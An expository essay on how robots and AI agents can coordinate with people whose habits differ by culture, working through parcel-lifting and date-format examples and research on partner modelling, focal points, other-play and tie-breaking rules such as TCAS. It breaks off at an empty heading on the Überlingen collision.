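A robot that always reaches left fails with 70% of its partners from population B. If it knew which population each partner came from, it could reach left with people from A and right with people from B. It would then match 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 77%, of its partners instead of 65%. But a partner's population isn't obvious, so the robot has to infer it from what the partner does or from some other clue.

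### From observed choices to a prediction

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, tells the robot how to do this:

1. Start with each population's share of the partners.
2. Multiply each share by the probability that someone from that population would make the choice the robot has seen. If it has seen several choices, multiply by the probability of each.
3. Divide each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. These are the new probabilities that the partner belongs to each population.
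4. Use them to work out how likely the partner is to reach left next time.
5. Reach for the more likely side.

In symbols, if population k has share wₖ and its members make choice c with probability pₖ(c), then after choices c₁ to cₙ

P(k | c₁, …, cₙ) = wₖ pₖ(c₁) … pₖ(cₙ) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(c₁) … pⱼ(cₙ)

Suppose the robot has watched its next partner reach for one parcel. We assume for now that, given a person's population, each of her choices is independent of her earlier ones.

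| | She reached left | She reached right |
|---|---|---|
| From A and made this choice | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| From B and made this choice | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Probability that she is from A | 0.56 / 0.65 = 0.86 | 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40 |
| Probability that she reaches left next | 0.73 | 0.50 |

If she reached left, the robot should reach left, as it would have done anyway. If she reached right, the two sides are now equally likely, so the robot gains nothing by changing. Its match rate is still 65%, because what it has learned about her population isn't enough to improve any of its decisions.

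After seeing a partner choose twice, the robot should reach right if the partner went right both times, which happens with 17.5% of partners. It then matches 62% of those partners instead of 38%, and its overall match rate rises to 69.2%.

The robot could also use a clue available before the first lift, such as the language a worker has chosen on her handset. If the clue correctly identifies 90% of workers from each population, the robot matches 71.6% of its partners by following it. For a clue that is right with probability a, the match rate is 0.23 + 0.54a, which is above 65% only if a is more than about 78%. A clue that is right 75% of the time is therefore not worth following.

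Even the 90% clue helps only partners from B. Their match rate rises from 30% to 66%, but the rate for partners from A falls from 80% to 74%, because the robot mistakes some of them for people from B.

### Whether people repeat themselves

Those figures apply if each person from A reaches left 80% of the time. If instead 80% of A's people always reach left and the rest always reach right, the robot can match a partner every time after seeing her choose once, and it no longer needs to consider her population.

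Most people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a worker repeats her last choice half the time and otherwise chooses afresh, with the usual probabilities for her population. The robot should then simply copy her last choice:

| Choices the robot has seen | Every choice independent | Repeats her last choice half the time | Always repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 65% | 82.5% | 100% |
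| 2 | 69.2% | 82.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 82.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 82.5% | 100% |

The first column cannot exceed 77%, because watching someone whose choices are independent only helps the robot identify her population. The other columns can exceed it because the robot learns about the person herself. If people repeat their last choice with probability s and otherwise choose afresh, copying that choice matches their next one with probability 0.65 + 0.35s. When s is a little more than a third, seeing one reach therefore helps the robot more than knowing for certain where someone comes from.

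Observation also works well when each population has a very strong custom. In the date example, 98% of each population keeps to its own order. Someone who writes 13/04/2026 has put the day first in that date. If 70% of writers are from A and 30% from B, this one date raises the probability that she is from B from 30% to 95%. A program could then read 03/04/2026 in her next message as 3 April, and would be right about 94% of the time even if she chose the order afresh for every date. It would be right more often if she always used the same order, as most people presumably do.

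Data are needed to show how consistent people are when they reach for parcels. The walkers in the circle experiments mostly favoured one side but did not always choose it, which is closest to the middle column.

Adapting to each partner doesn't help in a one-shot interaction, because the robot has no earlier choice to learn from. The robot also has to recognise a partner when she comes back. A company could use badges or cameras for this, but it would then hold a record of how each worker moves, and some workers may prefer a few failed lifts to being recorded.

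### One partner and the whole community

So far, the robot has known exactly how common each habit is in each population. A robot in a new warehouse would have to learn this from its partners, while also learning about the partners themselves. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, describe how people might solve the same problem when they learn what words mean to others. Their model is hierarchical, which means that it has beliefs at two levels. One is about the community as a whole (Θ), and the other is about what a particular partner k means by her words (φₖ). After observing some data Dₖ from that partner, the learner updates both together:

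P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". From right to left, the terms are the learner's belief about the community, the expectation about the partner based on that belief, and how well each hypothesis about the partner explains what she did. With a stranger, the learner relies on its belief about the community. As evidence about the partner accumulates, it outweighs the community's habits. It also changes the belief about the community, but only a little, because one person might be unusual.

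Suppose a robot arrives in a warehouse where each worker always reaches for the same side. It considers it equally likely that 90% or 10% of the workers reach left. It does ten lifts with its first partner, who reaches left every time, and then one lift with each of two other partners, who both reach right. Which side should it expect a fourth partner to reach for?

| How the robot learns | Probability that the fourth partner reaches left |
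|---|---|
| Pools all twelve reaches as if they came from twelve people | 90% |
| Starts afresh with every partner | 50% |
| Keeps people and community apart | 18% |

The first robot counts one person's habit ten times. The second never learns anything about the warehouse. The third counts one left-reacher and two right-reachers, so it reaches right with the newcomer but left again when its first partner returns.

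To test whether people learn in this way, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them into 23 groups of four. In each round, one player saw which of four abstract shapes was the target and described it in a chat box, and their partner tried to pick it out. Each pair played 16 rounds, with feedback after each, before switching partners. A coloured figure on the screen reminded players whom they were talking to.

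In games of this kind, a pair may start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and end with just "martini". The players in this experiment also used fewer words as they got used to a partner. When they met a new one, they went back to longer descriptions, which makes sense if the new partner might not understand the short names. But their first description for each new partner was shorter than their first description for the previous partner. Players who weren't currently paired also came to use more of the same words. The players seem to have learned about each partner separately and, more slowly, about the group.

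Practice alone might explain why people became briefer, but Hawkins and colleagues reply that it wouldn't explain why different groups settled on different names. The evidence against full pooling is also good. People lengthened their descriptions for a stranger, which someone who treated all partners as one would have no reason to do. Full pooling also predicted that agreement between partners would fall after the first change of partner (from 99% to 85% in simulations), but the researchers found no sign of this among people.

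In another experiment, with 278 people from Mechanical Turk, pairs had to build a vocabulary from 16 invented words such as "niwa". They got 19% correct in the first round, near the 25% expected from guessing, and most learned to communicate. Pairs that only had to tell apart clearly different objects ended up with different vocabularies from pairs that had to distinguish very similar ones. So a convention that an agent learns with someone may depend on what the task required.

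The two-level model leaves out the warehouse's two distinct populations, which matter most in the parcels example. Hawkins and colleagues note that one could add a level for communities within the community, and suggest that this may explain code-switching, in which bilingual speakers change language to suit the listener. A robot with three levels would start with the pool, guess a partner's population, and then learn about the partner. The middle level helps most in the first few lifts, and after that, if people are at all consistent, the robot hardly needs it.

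### Learning what people in general find obvious

Researchers have been building programs that predict people's choices in coordination games for about twenty years. Zuckerman and colleagues called their method focal point learning. They didn't give the learning program a raw description of each puzzle. Instead, they scored every option on four properties:

- Centrality: whether it is in the middle.
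- Extremeness: whether it is, say, the largest or the smallest.
- Firstness: whether it is first in the list, or closest to the player.
- Singularity: whether something about it is unique or rare.

For example, in the list 15, 18, 100, 8 and 13, the number 100 scores three because it is in the middle, is the largest and has an unusual number of digits. The number 18 has none of these properties and scores zero. The program then learned from people's answers how much weight to give each property.

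The researchers tested this on three games. In one, more than 275 people around the world chose among three piles of money on a coloured board. In the others, about 80 students each chose among five imaginary election candidates or seven shapes in a row. Programs trained on raw descriptions did little better than guessing, while programs trained on the four properties made 40% to 80% more correct predictions. When the researchers changed the money game's colours and the shape of its board, the program trained on raw descriptions fell to chance, but the one trained on the four properties was still right about 62% of the time.

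This program predicts what people in general will choose, not what a particular partner will. In terms of the parcels example, it is a better way to find a fixed default. Zuckerman and colleagues recommended collecting data from varied sources to remove cultural biases. That makes sense for an unknown partner, but it removes the information an agent would need to tell one population from another.

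They did show how a designer could restore some of it. They replaced the candidates' numbers with surnames, four of them common American names and the fifth Cohen, one of the most common names in Israel. The share of Israeli students choosing that candidate rose from 16% to 27%. Adding a fixed bonus for Cohen improved the program's rate of correct predictions by 9%. But the researchers had to know in advance that the name would stand out to Israeli students. In a country where few people are called Cohen, the bonus might be too large or favor the wrong candidate.

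### Negotiators in three countries

Gal, Kraus and colleagues designed a program to negotiate with people in different countries (*An adaptive agent for negotiating with people in different cultures*, 2011). It bargained repeatedly with the same person and adapted to the traits that person showed, without earlier data on how people in each country behaved. People in Lebanon did better than the program, and Gal and colleagues explain that it kept its promises so reliably that they could take advantage of it.

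*A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation* (Haim, Gal and colleagues, 2012) describes a later program that had such data. It played a game in which players take turns making offers and then decide how far to honour what they agreed. The program started with a model of how people in its partner's country usually behaved, then adjusted to the individual. In tests with 157 people in Lebanon, the United States and Israel, it outperformed people in all three countries.

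This fits the idea that knowledge of the population helps at the start, before the partner has revealed much about herself. But we can't credit the whole improvement to the population data, because the two programs may have differed in other ways. The program also didn't have to guess which country its partner was in. And outperforming people in a negotiation differs from coordinating with them, because a negotiator may use what it learns about someone to get more at her expense, whereas a robot that predicts which parcel she will take helps both of them.

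### Separating the task from the partner

A robot that learns everything afresh with each partner wastes effort, because most of what it needs to know is the same for everyone. It has to grip, lift and balance a parcel whichever one they choose. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divide an agent's program into one module for the task and a small separate module for each partner. Each module gives a probability for every action, and the agent multiplies them:

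probability of an action ∝ task module's probability × partner module's probability

Suppose there are four levers, and two of them pay out if both players pull the same one. The task module might give each good lever a probability of 0.45 and each bad one 0.05. If one partner's module gives 0.7 to one of the good levers and 0.1 to each of the others, the agent will pull that lever 85% of the time, the other good one 12% of the time and a bad one less than 3% of the time. For a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and starts a new partner module, so it mostly avoids the bad levers from the first attempt.

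Shih and colleagues divided the work between the modules in this way by training the task module to match the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. When only one option is good, the best response is the same for every partner, so the average is that response. When several options are equally good and partners differ, the average is spread across them, and the partner module has to select one.

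In an initial study of 23 pairs, people carried conventions from one task to another. Partners sat in separate rooms and chose among levers, seeing each other's choice after every attempt. They had five attempts at one set of problems and then moved to a new set. Pairs coordinated much better on their first attempt at a new problem if it had the same two good levers as an old one than if the good levers were different. Pairs that have found a match seem to stick with it, so partners who have already succeeded together may be more consistent than the population figures suggest.

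The agent adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives the researchers tested, both with artificial partners and with partners reconstructed from the pairs in the study. But the researchers programmed one group of artificial partners to pick one of the good options and never change. These partners match the right-hand column of the table above, where a single observation is enough. Each good option was also equally common across the group, so the agent had no majority default to start from.

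### A recent test with people

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive agent with live human partners. They used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to divide the work of making and delivering soup.

They first trained several programs, each practising with copies of itself in many randomly generated kitchens. Each program had a different random starting point, so they developed different habits. In one situation, some moved left while others went for the nearest pot. The researchers saved a copy of each program early, midway and late in its training, which gave them clumsy partners as well as skilled ones. They then trained a new agent with this mixed group and had it predict what the game would look like a moment later. To predict that well, the agent needs some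 idea of what its partner is about to do.

Seventy-three people recruited through Prolific played a short game with each of six agents, in random order. The new agent earned the highest scores, and players rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

The agent adapts mainly to its partner's skill. The researchers could tell from the agent's internal state, better than chance, whether it was playing with an early, middle or late copy, and they became more accurate as the game went on. With a poor partner, the agent put its onion in a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup got started. With a good partner, it used the closest pot and left the other to the partner. The same readings were loosely correlated with how much Overcooked experience human players reported.

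However, these results don't show that the agent would learn which side someone from B prefers, because she is not a less skilled version of someone from A. Zhang and colleagues say that the agent picks up a partner's broad skill rather than specific intentions. They compared players by experience, not by origin, and their training partners differed because of random numbers and unfinished training. If a habit is common in some population but no training partner has it, the agent may fail to adapt to it.

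The same paper includes a simpler test that more closely resembles the parcel case. Two agents on a grid had to go to the same one of two goals and stay there. An agent trained in many layouts, but only with copies of itself, did well when paired with a copy. When paired with an unfamiliar program in an unfamiliar layout, it scored only about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners. Unlike the workers reaching for parcels, these agents could watch each other move and change course. A robot that started its reach slowly might be able to do the same, and could then adapt even to someone it would meet only once.

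### When both sides adapt

All the match rates for adaptation so far rest on the assumption that the person carries on as usual while the robot learns, but people learn too. Suppose the robot reaches left and the worker reaches right, so the lift fails. If each then switches to the side the other chose, the next lift fails too, and so will every lift after it for as long as both keep switching.

If the robot changes sides after a failure with probability r and the worker does so with probability h, the next lift succeeds only if exactly one of them changes:

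probability of a match = r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)

The robot does best by always changing if the worker changes less than half the time, and by staying where it is if she changes more than half the time. If the designers don't know which she does, the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to change. The next lift then has an even chance of success whatever she does, and on average the pair will have one more failure before they match.

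Something similar happens in the model of Hawkins and colleagues. Suppose a speaker says "niwa" and means the circle, but the listener picks the square. The speaker learns that her partner takes "niwa" to mean the square, and the listener learns that his partner uses it for the circle. Each now has evidence for the meaning the other has given up. In simulations, pairs that began with a mistake still tended to reach agreement, but the meaning they settled on depended on later choices. The simulated players choose partly at random and give less weight to older rounds, which helps them recover from an early misunderstanding. A robot with a perfect memory and no randomness would have neither means of recovering.

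Designers can also avoid the problem by deciding who adapts and telling everyone. If workers know that the robot will follow their habits, they can stop trying to follow its own. Hawkins and colleagues mention that one partner may adapt more than the other, especially when they differ in power or ability, but leave this for later work. It seems reasonable for the robot to adapt, since it has no comfort or custom to give up.

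### Choosing differently with a machine

The robot's estimates will also be wrong if people treat it differently from a human colleague. Someone from A who reaches left with colleagues may expect the robot to take the closest parcel, or the one its makers would take.

Suppose only 60% of people from A reach left when their partner is a robot, instead of 80%, while people from B behave as before. A robot that always reached left would then match 51% of its partners instead of 65%. A leftward reach would also be weaker evidence that someone comes from A, because people from A would be only twice as likely as people from B to reach left, instead of 2.7 times as likely.

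Zuckerman and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it agreed with the answer of someone who had played the same game, but those players were trying to match other people. They might have answered differently if they had known that their partner was a program. Shih and colleagues' reconstructed partners have the same weakness, because the recorded choices came from games between two people. Zhang and colleagues' players faced the agents directly, which is a better test of how people respond to a program.

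Designers can avoid much of the problem by collecting their data from people working with the robot. They may need to collect new data later, because people will learn what to expect from robots. In a hierarchical model, someone who has worked with three robots that reach left will probably expect a fourth to do the same.

### People who have moved

The calculation also assumes that everyone belongs to one population and keeps its habits, but evidence on bilingual Arabic readers and people who move between French cities suggests that many people don't.

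Suppose some of the workers from B have lived among people from A for years and now also reach left 80% of the time. If these workers make up more than 40% of those from B, most reaches by people from B go left. The robot should then reach left with everybody, so even knowing exactly where each worker comes from would not help it choose.

Bilingual people are harder to adapt to because their habits may depend on the situation. Someone may write dates with the day first in an email to her family and the month first at work. If a program mixes the two, she will look inconsistent, although she follows a strict rule. It would do better to learn her habit separately for each setting, but then it would have less evidence about each.

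### Guessing from a name or an accent

Before the first lift, a robot might guess a worker's population from her name or accent, but both are poor guides to her habits. Her surname may come from a husband or a great-grandfather, and her accent may show which language she learned first but not which country she has worked in for twenty years.

Such guesses are especially unreliable for small groups. Suppose only 5% of partners come from B, and a program correctly classifies 90% of people from each population by accent. Of every 1,000 partners, it will correctly label 45 people from B and wrongly label 95 people from A. About two-thirds of the people it labels as B come from A. If the robot reached right with everyone labeled B, it would match only 36% of them, compared with 64% if it ignored the label. A designer who knew only that the program was "90% accurate" could easily make the mistake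 of relying on the label.

When B's share is 30%, the same accuracy makes the clue worth using on average, but one in ten people from A will still get the wrong treatment. The robot will match them 20% of the time instead of 80%, and because names don't change, the same people will be affected each time. Letting behaviour override the guess fixes this. With the figures above, one leftward reach by someone labelled B is just enough to make left the better choice again. A robot that relied on the label before every lift and ignored past behaviour would keep failing indefinitely with anyone it had mislabelled.

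Some workers will object even if the guess is right. A woman from B may not want a machine to treat her as a foreigner because of how she speaks, especially if her colleagues can see it. There is also a legal risk, because a British employer generally can't justify treating someone worse for her ethnic or national origin. A robot that learns only from what each worker does avoids most of these objections, but its match rate on the first lift is 65%.

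### Asking the partner

If there is time to speak, the robot can ask its partner, "Which parcel are you going to take?" Her answer should raise the match rate almost to 100%, and she doesn't have to reveal anything about her background. A truthful answer to "Where are you from?" raises the rate to 77% at best.

The robot should also ask what a worker will do on this lift rather than what she usually does. Someone who usually takes the left-hand parcel may take the other one today, and people may not know their own habits. Once a worker has said "left", though, she has a good reason to reach left, because she knows the robot heard her.

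As with the imagined coin tosses, word order can push people towards one answer. Zuckerman and colleagues found that, among people trying to match a partner, 23 of the 30 asked "Heads or tails?" chose heads, while 16 of the 29 asked "Tails or heads?" chose tails. But a robot that asks "Left or right?" only has to follow the answer, so it doesn't matter if the word order influenced it.

Questions take time, and people may find them tiresome. Compared with always reaching left, asking before every lift prevents failures in about 35% of lifts, so it is worthwhile if a question is less than 35% as burdensome as a failed lift. If a failure wastes ten seconds, the question and answer can take up to three and a half seconds. The robot can ask a partner who always does the same thing once and remember the answer. It would have to keep asking someone whose choices vary, but it could limit its questions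 to people it finds hard to predict.

Hawkins and colleagues write that people discover misunderstandings through signals such as clarifying questions, nods and puzzled looks, although their model doesn't include these. A program that reads dates could also use clarifying questions sparingly. It doesn't need to ask about 13/04/2026, but it can ask whether 03/04/2026 is in March or April if the writer's earlier messages don't make that clear.

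Asking doesn't help when two people are about to kiss on the cheek or when drivers meet on a narrow road. It also requires some shared language, and even simple words can mislead. If the robot is facing the worker, her left is its right, so it would do better to ask her to point.

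## Avoiding tie-breaks that depend on culture

Asking the partner works if there is time. If there isn't, designers can try to base the choice on something unrelated to where anyone grew up. They can make one option stand out, let chance decide and then repeat whatever worked, or publish a rule for everyone to learn.

### The only one of its kind

Two people who find different things striking can still agree on an option that is the only one of its kind. Aharon and colleagues set out when this works. Suppose each player sorts the options into groups whose members she finds equally salient. Two players who sort the options in the same way can share a single focal point, even if they disagree about how striking each group is, under either of two conditions:

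- Only one option is in a group by itself.
- Several options are in groups by themselves, but both players rank the same one highest.

For example, suppose two people have to choose the same number from 1 to 9, and both think only about how far each number is from the middle. They pair 1 with 9, 2 with 8 and so on, which leaves 5 as the only number without a pair. They can both choose 5 even if one of them finds the ends of the range more striking, as long as they look for a unique number instead of picking from the pair they find most striking. If they also notice which number comes first, 1 is unique as well, and they have to agree on whether 1 or 5 is the better choice.

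Language models face this problem too. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), one way for two players to earn the full reward was to choose the same number from 2 to 10. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 chose 6 because it is the midpoint, and described meeting in the middle as a common human convention. The paper reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 identified different focal points in the same payoffs. A person might just as well choose 2 because it comes first. A model's description of human conventions is weak evidence of what people would do.

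Two identical parcels meet neither condition, because they differ only in position and the two populations favour opposite sides. The warehouse would have to add a cue, such as a red sticker on one parcel. If the robot always reaches for the parcel with the sticker, more than 65% of partners have to choose that parcel for this rule to beat always reaching left.

Fewer people than that need to follow the sticker deliberately. Suppose a share f of partners look for it and the rest follow their usual habits. If the sticker is on the left-hand parcel half the time, habit leads the rest to the marked parcel half the time, so the match rate is f + (1 − f)/2. This is above 65% if f is above 30%.

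| What the robot reaches for | Partners from A | Partners from B | All partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left parcel, no sticker | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Sticker, placed at random, 30% follow it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sticker, always on the left, 30% follow it | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.755 |
| Sticker, placed at random, 60% follow it | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sticker, always on the left, 60% follow it | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

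When 30% of workers follow a randomly placed sticker, the robot succeeds as often on average as it would by always reaching left, but it succeeds equally often with both populations. Tossing a coin also gives both populations the same match rate, but that rate is only 50%. Always putting the sticker on the left gives a higher average match rate because the cue and A's habit then point to the same parcel. B's workers also do much better than they would without a sticker, although they still do worse than A's.

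### Noticing the cue and trusting it

Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, tested whether people choose an option that is the only one of its kind. They showed students at the Technion in Israel a disk with five equal sectors, two black and three white. One white sector lay between the two black ones, and the other two white ones were next to each other. Each player had to choose the same sector as a partner, but the researchers rotated the disk at random and sometimes turned it over between players, so nobody could use a label such as "top" or "clockwise".

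If both players choose a black sector, they match only half the time, because nothing distinguishes one black sector from the other. They always match if both choose the white sector between the black ones, but only 11 of 30 students chose it on their first attempt with a partner.

Some students probably didn't notice it. To check, Blume and Gneezy had another 30 students play alone, trying to choose the same sector twice, with the disk rotated and perhaps turned over in between. This time 17 of the 30 chose the unique sector on their first choice. So some people seem to have noticed it but not trusted a partner to notice it too. Among 80 other people who played with a partner in nearly the same situation, 18 chose the unique sector and 56 chose a black one. When Blume and Gneezy combined these 80 with the original 30, the difference between playing with a partner and playing alone was too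 large to attribute to chance.

A robot paired with one of those 80 people would match their choice 22.5% of the time by choosing the unique sector and 35% of the time by choosing a black one. It should therefore avoid the unique sector, even though choosing it would work perfectly if everyone did so. Cultural differences don't explain this, since even students at the same university failed to agree.

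Practice helped a great deal. After playing against themselves, 24 of the 30 students chose the unique sector with a partner, even though nobody had told them whether their earlier choices matched. Playing both roles may have shown them what a partner could recognise. A short exercise like this might help new workers use a structural cue, but a conspicuous sticker would be easier. When the two black sectors were next to each other, which made the unique white one harder to spot, only 8 of 30 students chose it when they first played against themselves, and only 4 of 30 chose it with a partner.

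### What people notice in a scene

A sticker is culture-neutral only if people from both populations are about equally likely to notice and follow it. Abitbol reviews experiments by the psychologists Masuda and Nisbett that give some reason to doubt that they are. In one, Japanese and American participants described animated underwater scenes. The Japanese said more about the surroundings and how things were related. They also recognised objects more accurately in their original setting than in a new one, while the setting made little difference to the Americans. In another, people looked for small differences between images. Compared with Americans, East Asians were more sensitive to changes in the context than to changes in the main objects.

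Designers should therefore place cues so that they point to the same option. Suppose one parcel has a sticker and the other is nearer the door. Someone who concentrates on the parcels may choose the first, while someone who pays more attention to the surroundings may choose the second. If the sticker were on the parcel nearer the door, both people would choose that one.

These experiments tested description, memory and the detection of changes, so they don't show that Japanese and American people would choose different parcels. A large red sticker might be obvious to almost everyone, but even a moderate difference in attention would make the cue work less equally for the two groups. If 50% of A's workers and 20% of B's followed a randomly placed sticker, the match rates would be 75% and 60%, which is still a much smaller gap than the one between 80% and 30%.

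The coordination experiments also suggest that some structural cues work better across populations than others. Israeli and Chinese students coordinated about equally well using closeness and equality. Abitbol's international players still agreed on an equal split of money, but not on the bridge on the map. Designers should test a structural cue with people from each population instead of assuming that geometric cues work equally well for everyone.

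### Training an agent to ignore labels

Designers can also train an agent to rely only on structure. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, developed a method called other-play to prevent the arbitrary habits that copies of a program pick up by practising together. The training program shuffles the labels of interchangeable options separately for each copy, so one copy's "left" may be the other's "right". A habit based on the label then works no better than chance. The agent looks for the strategy with the highest value of

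average over all shuffles φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy and J is the score they earn together. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Nine pay 1 point if both players pull the same one, and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained separately in the ordinary way each settle on one of the nine levers, and with no labels to guide them, two such agents can expect only about 0.11 points. Other-play agents choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that shuffling can't disguise.

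People can still use the labels. If the levers were numbered, many people might pull number one, just as many choose 1 when asked to match on any positive number. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human focal points usually depend on labels with a shared meaning. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) formally defines their informal assumption that players have no labels, but the assumption is still false for most human partners. An other-play robot would treat two identical parcels as interchangeable and match half its partners, compared with 65% if it always reached left. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that removing arbitrary conventions doesn't tell agents what to coordinate on instead, and proposes using what both agents are paying attention to.

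Other-play does help when the alternative is a habit that no person shares. Hu and colleagues tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about colour or number. Some agents trained in the ordinary way developed private codes. One used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but another took it to mean "play your second card". Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points out of 25 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with an ordinarily trained one. Shuffling the colours doesn't prevent every private code, though. One other-play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which stays the same however the colours are shuffled.

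Experienced human Hanabi players have their own conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared how often played cards failed with how often they should fail if players used only the literal content of hints. The actual failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than expected for people on a Hanabi website, but less than 2 points lower for an agent trained to read earlier moves literally. Partners hinting at useful cards may explain part of the difference, so it may not measure convention alone. But the website's community publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players. An agent that ignored them would miss much of what these partners were trying to communicate, though it might suit a beginner.

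### Letting chance decide

Two people or agents who will work together repeatedly don't need to coordinate on the first try. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied the best strategies for repeated coordination games in which players have the same preferences, including cases where a past success becomes a focal point. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, describe Haller and Crawford's proposal for two options that the players can't tell apart. Each player chooses at random, with equal probability, until their choices match. Then both repeat the successful choice, or both alternate between the two options.

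Suppose the robot and a worker follow the version in which both repeat. Let M be the expected number of misses before their first match. Half the time they match at once, and half the time they miss and are back where they started, so

M = ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 + M)

which gives M = 1. They should expect one failed lift in total, however long they work together.

The robot and the worker can expect fewer failed lifts if they use defaults on the first lift and toss coins only if it fails. If the robot starts on the left and the worker follows her habit, the first lift fails 35% of the time. Each first failure leads to one more failed lift on average, so the expected total is 0.35 × 2, or 0.70 failed lifts. If the robot knows the worker's population and starts on the side that population favours, the first lift fails 23% of the time, and the expected total falls to 0.23 × 2, or 0.46.

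Knowing the population therefore saves 0.54 of a failed lift compared with a random start, and 0.24 compared with starting on the left. These savings can't grow after the first match, so they matter less the longer the pair works together:

| Lifts together | Failed lifts, random start | Failed lifts, starting left | Failed lifts, population known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 23% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 26% | 17% |
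| 10 | 10% | 7% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.46% |

Defaults matter most when people meet only once or when the first failure does serious harm. A robot that works with the same person for a month can start on either side and switch with little loss if that fails. But a car that meets an oncoming driver can't safely pick a side at random, because a wrong choice could cause a crash.

Only the robot has to choose a side at random, but the worker has to keep to the side that worked. If she repeats herself only half the time, a robot that copies her last choice would still fail in about 17 or 18 of every 100 lifts, many more failures than a good first guess could prevent.

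Goyal and Janssen object that even the advice to repeat a success needs a convention. Two players who have matched on the left can both stay on the left, or both alternate between left and right. They will match every time if they follow the same plan, but only every second time if one stays and the other alternates. People who are used to taking turns might well alternate, although the pairs in Shih and colleagues' lever experiment tended to carry successful choices into new problems.

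With three identical parcels, this problem disappears. Each player picks one at random. If they match, they repeat the choice, because they have no shared way to decide which of the other two parcels to switch to. If they miss, both can go next to the one parcel that neither chose. They miss at most once, with probability two-thirds, so the expected number of misses is 0.67. That is slightly better than the 0.70 for two parcels when the robot starts on the left, and the method requires no knowledge of anyone's habits. But the worker would have to understand why the third parcel is the right choice after a miss, and the results from the Technion students suggest that many people wouldn't see this without being shown.

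### Dates in one order

A published rule removes the need to guess if people know it and expect each other to follow it. ISO 8601, first published in 1988, does this for dates by putting the year first, so 3 April 2026 becomes 2026-04-03. Because the largest unit comes first, sorting these dates as text also puts them in chronological order.

Suppose the company replaces the ambiguous label on its parcels, 03/04/2026, with 2026-04-03. Hardly anybody writes the year, then the day, then the month, so even a loader who has never heard of the standard will probably read it correctly. If 98% of people in each population do so, a mixed pair matches with probability 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.96, compared with 0.04 for the old label. Only the writer has to learn the new format, and software can write the date for her.

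The standard also covers times. In 2026-04-03T09:00+09:00, the T separates the date from the time, and +09:00 gives the offset from universal time. This is nine in the morning in Tokyo, but eight in the evening of 2 April in New York. Without the offset, two people could agree on the date and still join a call many hours apart.

A date format doesn't ensure that everyone uses the same calendar. Thai official documents usually number years in the Buddhist era, in which 2026 is 2569. Someone who expects 2026 will probably notice that something is wrong if a label says 2569, but may not notice if the day and month are reversed.

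### Ships that meet head-on

At sea, a misunderstanding can be much more dangerous. When two power-driven vessels on opposite or nearly opposite courses risk colliding, Rule 14 of the international collision regulations requires each to turn to starboard, its own right, so that they pass with their left sides facing each other.

Both captains can follow the same instruction because it refers to each ship's own right. If one ship were heading north and the other south, and both turned east, they would still be on course to collide. The parcel workers, however, have to go to the same place, so an instruction that depends on which way each person is facing would fail if they stood on opposite sides of the parcels.

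Captains must also agree about when the rule applies. If one thinks the ships are meeting head-on and the other thinks they will pass safely, only one might turn. The regulations therefore require a captain in doubt to assume that the ships are meeting head-on. Following the regulations takes far more than following the date standard, since officers have to learn them before taking charge of a ship and recognise the situation in time.

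### Which aircraft climbs

Two aircraft on a collision course can avoid each other if one climbs and the other descends. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control and gives pilots spoken instructions. When two aircraft both have it, their systems coordinate roughly as follows:

1. Each system tracks the other aircraft and estimates whether climbing or descending would create more distance.
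2. The system that detects the danger first usually chooses a direction and sends its choice to the other aircraft.
3. The other system chooses the opposite direction.
4. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, they compare their aircraft's 24-bit addresses. The system with the higher address reverses its choice.

Two aircraft running identical programs could keep changing direction together, like two pedestrians who step the same way twice, unless something distinguishes them. Every aircraft has a different numeric address, so exactly one of the two has the higher number. Comparing addresses doesn't depend on the pilots' language or on which side of the road they drive at home.

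The company could use the same idea after a failed lift by telling everyone that the robot will change sides and the worker should stay where she is. A failed lift would then always be followed by a match, instead of by one more miss on average. This would halve the expected number of misses, to 0.50 with a random start, 0.35 starting on the left and 0.23 if the robot knew the worker's population.

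### The collision at Überlingen

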